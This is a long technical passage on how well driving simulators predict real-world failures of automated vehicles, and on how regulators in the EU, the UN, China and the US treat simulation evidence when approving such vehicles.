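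- **Software-in-the-loop:** the car, the track and the sensor data are all simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real car drives, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car drives and uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual objects into the sensor data.
- **Real:** nothing is simulated.

The study tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end neural network, trained on real images, that steered using a camera. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. Of the three track layouts, the easy one had obstacles on straight sections, the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and the third was in a different room that was not in the network's training data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

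| System and layout | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

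In pure simulation, 5 of 29 runs failed, and in reality 7 of 29 did, but no run failed in both. The same neural network failed only in simulation in one room and only in reality in the other, so a tester could not have corrected for the error by assuming that the simulator was always too harsh or always too lenient.

The simulated car's left turns had a radius about 45% too small. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs removed that error by using the real car, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs of the hard layout. The simulated images are probably the reason. On a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored about 0.2 against real images, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.8 to 0.9.

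Lambertenghi and colleagues isolated the effect of perception in the modular system by giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, both in simulation and on the real car. All eight real runs then succeeded, and the average difference between simulated and real paths on the hard layout fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The failures on the real car had come from perception errors that did not occur in simulation.

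This fits the interviews in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), where engineers at several companies said that whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on its purpose. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but it still requires a real vehicle and a place to drive it. The experiment used only three to eight runs per cell, one small car and a simulator without photorealistic images. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

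A larger test of whether simulation misses real failures used a physical robot that navigates with a neural network. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) repeated simulated perturbations on this robot. The simulation had predicted 67% of the physical failures. The other 28 failures came from perturbations that looked harmless in simulation but made the real robot go out of bounds. Road vehicles have different sensors and software, so the 67% figure does not apply to them.

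### Disagreement between simulators

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than testing on a track, and it shows how much a test result depends on the simulator. In one example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a lane-keeping system drove the same 70 m, three-bend road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Across the study, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid, meaning they also occurred in the other simulators. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every case in two simulators.

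*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired detailed simulators with fast ones that use simpler vehicle physics and give the driving software exact object positions. It tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. Tests ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast in the simpler simulators, but a scenario that is safe in one kind of simulator can fail in the other. When failures are rare, a high rate of agreement can be weak evidence that two simulators fail the same scenarios. If each independently failed a random 10% of scenarios, they would still agree on 82%.

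Partial agreement between simulators can still save time if a program can predict where they will agree. SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios that have run in both a fast simulator and a detailed one. It uses the fast simulator where the classifier predicts the same verdict from both, and the detailed one otherwise. Within the same time limit, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues counted only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, but they did not check any of them on a real vehicle.

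Agreement between simulators can't replace a test on the real vehicle. In the model-car experiment, the software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests used the same simulated images, and both wrongly predicted that the end-to-end system would fail the hard layout every time.

### What 235 studies measured

Few researchers have measured how often simulated and real tests give the same verdict. An October 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications. In 179 of the 235, researchers tried to reduce the gap. They most often measured sensor data and perception, such as image similarity or detector accuracy, which they did in 107 studies (46%). They measured driving behaviour or trajectories in 96 studies (41%) and safety outcomes in 34 (14%).

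Even the 34 studies do not all compare simulated and real outcomes, because a study can report a collision rate from simulation alone. Of these, 26 report collision rates and eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Only three of the 235 studies report all four kinds of measurement, including vehicle dynamics. The search excluded unpublished company work, so manufacturers may have better evidence than the published studies do. Outsiders can rarely check the published results because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

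Mapping simulated results to real ones requires paired runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, so that false alarms can be counted separately from failures the simulator missed. Tracks tests of simulated failures alone can reveal false alarms, but finding missed failures requires track runs of tests that passed in simulation. For a full-size car with a complete driving system, GoMentum provides only fifteen such runs. The model car and the robot provide stronger evidence that simulators miss failures, but neither shows how often a modern driving simulator does so.

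### Searching recorded drives for a simulated failure

Companies and researchers have many hours of recordings from real roads, some of which may contain the situation that caused a simulated failure. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for that situation using a Scenic program as the query. Unlike the earlier version for static scenes, this method also checks how road users behave over time.

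The search uses labels that give each object's type, position, direction and lane in every frame, rather than the images themselves. A prediction model adds each object's basic behaviour, such as "follow lane", "change lane" or "turn left", and can list several possibilities when the prediction is uncertain. A recording matches the program if it contains a chosen number of consecutive frames in which the program could have generated the first frame as a starting scene and every object in the program behaves as the program allows. The recording may also contain vehicles and pedestrians that aren't in the program.

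The algorithm works as follows:

1. It translates each behaviour in the program into a *state machine*, a diagram of what the object may do next and under what conditions.
2. It assigns each object in the program to a recorded object of the same type, for example the ego vehicle to car 5.
3. It picks a stretch of the recording of the required length and checks the starting scene.
4. It moves through the stretch frame by frame and keeps only the states that fit the recorded behaviour. If no state remains for some object, it tries the next stretch.
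5. If no stretch fits, it tries another assignment of objects. When it has tried them all, it reports that there is no match.

In the paper's example, the ego vehicle follows its lane until it comes within a threshold distance of a stationary car, chosen at random between 1 and 15 m, and then changes lanes. A recording shows one stationary car and one moving car. The algorithm first assigns the ego vehicle to the stationary car, which fails because the ego vehicle never stands still in the program. It then assigns the ego vehicle to the moving car and the other vehicle to the stationary one. At 20 m from the stationary car, the program allows only lane following. At 14 m it allows either behaviour, because the threshold could be above or below 14 m. The moving car keeps following its lane at 14 m and changes lanes at 10 m, so the recording matches the program.

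Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a match exactly when one exists, provided the translation into state machines is correct. The proof covers only part of the Scenic language, in which programs cannot assign variables and a behaviour's conditions can depend only on the current frame. The GoMentum pedestrian, who pauses for one to three seconds, would be hard to express within these limits because the program would need to track how long the pause had lasted.

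The researchers tested the method on 20 short videos from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with five for each of four scenarios. It gave the right answer for 16 videos (80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%). The errors came from wrong labels, such as when the behaviour label of a car turning left switched from "turn left" to "turn right". Two language models from 2024 scored 45% and 60% when given the same videos, although they also had to identify which objects were involved.

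A search with two objects took a fraction of a second, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording. Adding objects slowed the search more. Eight objects of the same type have 40,320 possible assignments, and the search did not finish within its ten-second limit.

A match shows only that something the program could generate has happened on a real road. To find out whether the simulated failure also occurs on real data, an engineer has to run the software on the matching recording, a step this experiment did not include. If a detector misses the same kind of object in the real images, the failure is not just a product of simulated graphics. If it detects the object, the simulated failure may be a false alarm, or the recording may lack the feature that caused it. For example, a query for traffic cones in front of a parked car would return cars of every colour. If the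 failure depends on the car being orange and the labels don't include colour, someone would have to pick out the orange cars by hand.

If no match is found, that shows only that the situation does not appear in the labelled data. The method also suits perception better than planning, because a recording does not react to the software under test. The method can show that a detector misses a pedestrian for a second, but not whether the car would then have stopped in time.

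## Simulation results as evidence in safety approval

Regulators deciding whether to approve a self-driving vehicle rarely have much direct evidence that the manufacturer's simulator predicts real failures. Under new international rules, a simulation result is therefore only one part of a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

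### From a simulation result to a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its valet parking system avoids people who step out from between parked cars. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of walking speed, hiding place and floor gradient. Track tests of a few dozen combinations show whether the real car stops where the simulated one did. Recordings from car parks show how fast people walk there, and an audit checks that the car and the simulator use the same software version. If the track tests show that the real brakes are weaker on a wet ramp, the evidence no longer supports the simulated results for wet ramps, but it still supports those for dry, level floors.

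Physical tests alone could not support the overall safety claim. In Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission suggests one possible target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 30 million hours of fleet operation without a death. The regulation's lane-keeping test, by contrast, has to last at least five minutes.

After approval, the manufacturer must also notify authorities of serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before launch. These reports can show that a simulator was too lenient, but only once the vehicles are in traffic.

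### What a credibility assessment asks for

The same regulation sets out how a manufacturer must justify its trust in a simulator, a process called *credibility assessment*. The manufacturer documents the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority examines it, may run physical tests of its own, and determines the range of uses for which it will accept the simulator's results. Applied to the example of a car braking for a pedestrian, the main steps are:

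1. Control the versions. The manufacturer stores every simulator version that produced data for approval and links each result to its version and settings. It must be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, which testers often could not do with CARLA.
2. Document the people and the data. The manufacturer shows that the teams who validate and use the simulator have suitable training, and records which data they used to adjust and check it.
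3. Define the scope. The manufacturer states the simulator's assumptions and limits and justifies the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results. Here the scope might be level roads, speeds up to 12 m/s, and a clearance within 1 m of the real one.
4. Verify the code. Engineers estimate numerical errors and look for inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically. This step should catch the simple speed update that shortened the stopping distance by 0.6 m and eliminated every dry-road collision.
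5. Find the sensitive inputs. Engineers change each input slightly and see how much the result moves. Reducing the wet-road braking rate from 4 to 3.5 m/s² adds 2.6 m to the stopping distance, so this rate needs careful measurement.
6. Compare with reality. Engineers check quantities such as position, detection rate and the moment of braking against physical tests. They can do this for the sensors, the vehicle and the environment separately or for the whole system.
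7. Carry the uncertainty through to the result. If the wet-road braking rate could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s², the car needs between 22 and 26.6 m to stop. A simulated pass with the pedestrian 25 m ahead then proves little, and the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

The regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer proposes one, so two companies can submit simulators of very different accuracy. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator performs equally well in other scenarios. The research on conformance found that measurements can't show this without an assumption about how quickly the error changes between situations. The assessor has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

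### ISO/PAS 34506

ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on the qualification of virtual test environments, on 7 October. It gives authorities and manufacturers common criteria and procedures for assessing a test environment in both open-loop and closed-loop use. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO's earlier catalogue entry for the draft listed examples ranging from pure software simulation to set-ups with a real vehicle.

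According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard requires a developer to provide evidence about the simulation environment at three levels: its performance, its development, and its use. The standard does not cover the performance of the driving system or the validation of individual models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models. A developer with a qualified environment therefore still has to show separately that, for example, its tyre model is accurate.

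Qualification can support an application under the new UN regulation but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a British company that develops learned driving software and contributed to the document, told Highways News that it hopes the document will be extended to the latest simulation methods. This suggests that the document doesn't yet fully cover simulators that generate their sensor data with neural networks.

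### What current rules accept

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two closely related regulations. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria, and that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. However, the United Nations' (2026) formal notice for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so that regulation can't enter into force before late January 2027.

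The developer chooses most of the scenarios as part of its safety case. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks. The assessor selects scenarios to confirm the developer's claims. An EU proposal to clarify the draft, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), allows the assessor to run these tests virtually if they are within the simulator's capability. The tests can also include situations outside the operational design domain, for example to see whether a system not designed for snow recognizes that it should stop.

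Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, simulation can support approval, particularly where a physical test would be difficult, but it can't be the sole basis for approval or replace the required physical tests. Authorities must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the vehicle's domain, such as tests with a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. They choose the combinations of speed, road curvature and other values for the tests. The manufacturer must generate further scenarios for other foreseeable dangers.

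For some scenarios, the regulation also fixes the point at which a collision becomes excusable. If a road user enters the lane of an ordinary automated car, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 s before braking starts and 0.3 s for the brakes to reach full force. At 12 m/s the limit is 1.25 s, or 15 m. The pedestrian in the braking example is always at least 16 m ahead, and the requirement applies in all weather, so every collision in that example would violate it if the pedestrian had been visible for at least 0.72 s before stepping out. The car covers 8.6 m in that time. If it reacted as soon as it saw the pedestrian, it could stop even on the wet road, so the rule in effect requires it to anticipate.

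A European Commission amendment of March 2026 adds a list of scenarios for valet parking. In one, testers use up to eight locations, including one behind a curve on a ramp, for the smallest object that the system must detect. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its system's domain, while the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

In August, China issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027, 肖 reports. China's representative told a UN working group in January that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. This suggests that it combines simulation, track tests and road tests in a similar way to the draft. The GlobalAutoRegs meeting record does not show whether the added provisions fix the scenarios or leave them to the developer.

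**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve driving software before sale. At the federal level, developers can therefore choose their own scenarios and decide how much to rely on simulation. Some states, including California, require their own permits. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

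### Waymo's simulations and its world model

In a study published in 2021, Waymo researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided all 52 simulated collisions. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39, and it made no difference in three cases where another vehicle hit it from behind. The test is more convincing because Waymo didn't invent the situations. But all the crashes involved human drivers, so replaying them can't reveal errors that only software makes, such as failing to detect traffic cones in front of an orange car.

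In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model to simulate situations that its cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, an encounter with an elephant or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and it produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control how the ego vehicle drives and how the road and traffic are laid out, and they can change conditions such as the weather with written instructions. The model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation.

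Waymo's announcement illustrated the model with videos. It did not report how often the driving software makes the same decisions with generated sensor data as with real data, the measurement a safety case would need most.

More evidence is available for learned models of traffic. Since 2023 Waymo has run a public competition in which each model produces 32 possible eight-second continuations of a recorded scene. The score depends on how well the speeds, distances and road positions match what really happened. This provides useful evidence about ordinary traffic over a few seconds, but little about crashes and none about camera or lidar data. The Michigan researchers' simulated traffic did match real crash rates, partly because they had adjusted it to do so.

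The main reason to use a world model is to simulate rare events, but its accuracy is hardest to check for those events. Almost nobody has lidar recordings of a car approaching a tornado, for example. Waymo could test part of the process on common events by hiding the lidar data from a real drive, generating it from the camera images, and running the perception software on both versions. If the results agreed well, the generated tornado data would be more credible, but heavy flying debris might still affect a real lidar in ways missing from the model's training data.

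A learned simulator also makes some steps of a credibility assessment harder. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can lower the road's grip by 10% and measure the effect. In a learned simulator, a written request for a wet road changes the images, but the engineer must check separately whether the other cars also take longer to stop.

### Published, secret and random test sets

If an authority publishes its test cases, anyone can repeat them and compare vehicles directly, but developers can also prepare for them. Suppose a car fails 5% of the test cases that a scenario program can produce. If the authority always uses the same 100 cases, the developer can correct the software for those cases alone and get a perfect score while the car still fails 5% of the others. If the authority instead generates 100 new random cases for each test, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one failure.

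The EU avoids much of this problem by publishing the scenarios but letting the authority choose the exact values. A developer knows that a pedestrian will cross at 5 km/h but not how fast the car will be going, so it has to prepare for the whole range of speeds, as the authority intends. Developers can still neglect situations that are not on the list, so their duty to generate further scenarios matters.

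Secret test cases are harder to audit. A developer whose car fails can't tell whether the collision was avoidable or the simulator was at fault, and the public can't tell whether the authority chose easy cases. The set also gradually becomes public if the authority reveals each failed case so that engineers can fix the fault. Virtual tests may leak even sooner if they run on the manufacturer's own computers.

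Random tests can be unpredictable and open to inspection. The authority could publish the scenario program and the sampler, have the developer submit a final software version, and only then pick the random seed by public lottery. Anyone could then regenerate the same test cases. The EU regulation leaves room for an authority to choose test values this way but doesn't require it.

The authority would have to limit or at least count the attempts, because a faulty car retested on enough fresh draws is likely to pass eventually by luck. Random sets also make comparisons less precise. If two cars have the same 5% failure rate and each is tested on a different set of 100 cases, their scores will typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance. Testing both cars on the same cases usually reduces the difference, but then both developers have to submit their software before the draw.

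A random test of this size will also usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one test case in 8,000, as in the earlier example of a narrow range of car colours, 100 random cases will miss it about 99% of the time. So the authority has to rely on the developer's much larger search for such faults. It can audit that search if the developer keeps the scenario programs, the sampler settings, the total number of runs and every counterexample, including those that engineers dismissed as unavoidable or blamed on the simulator.
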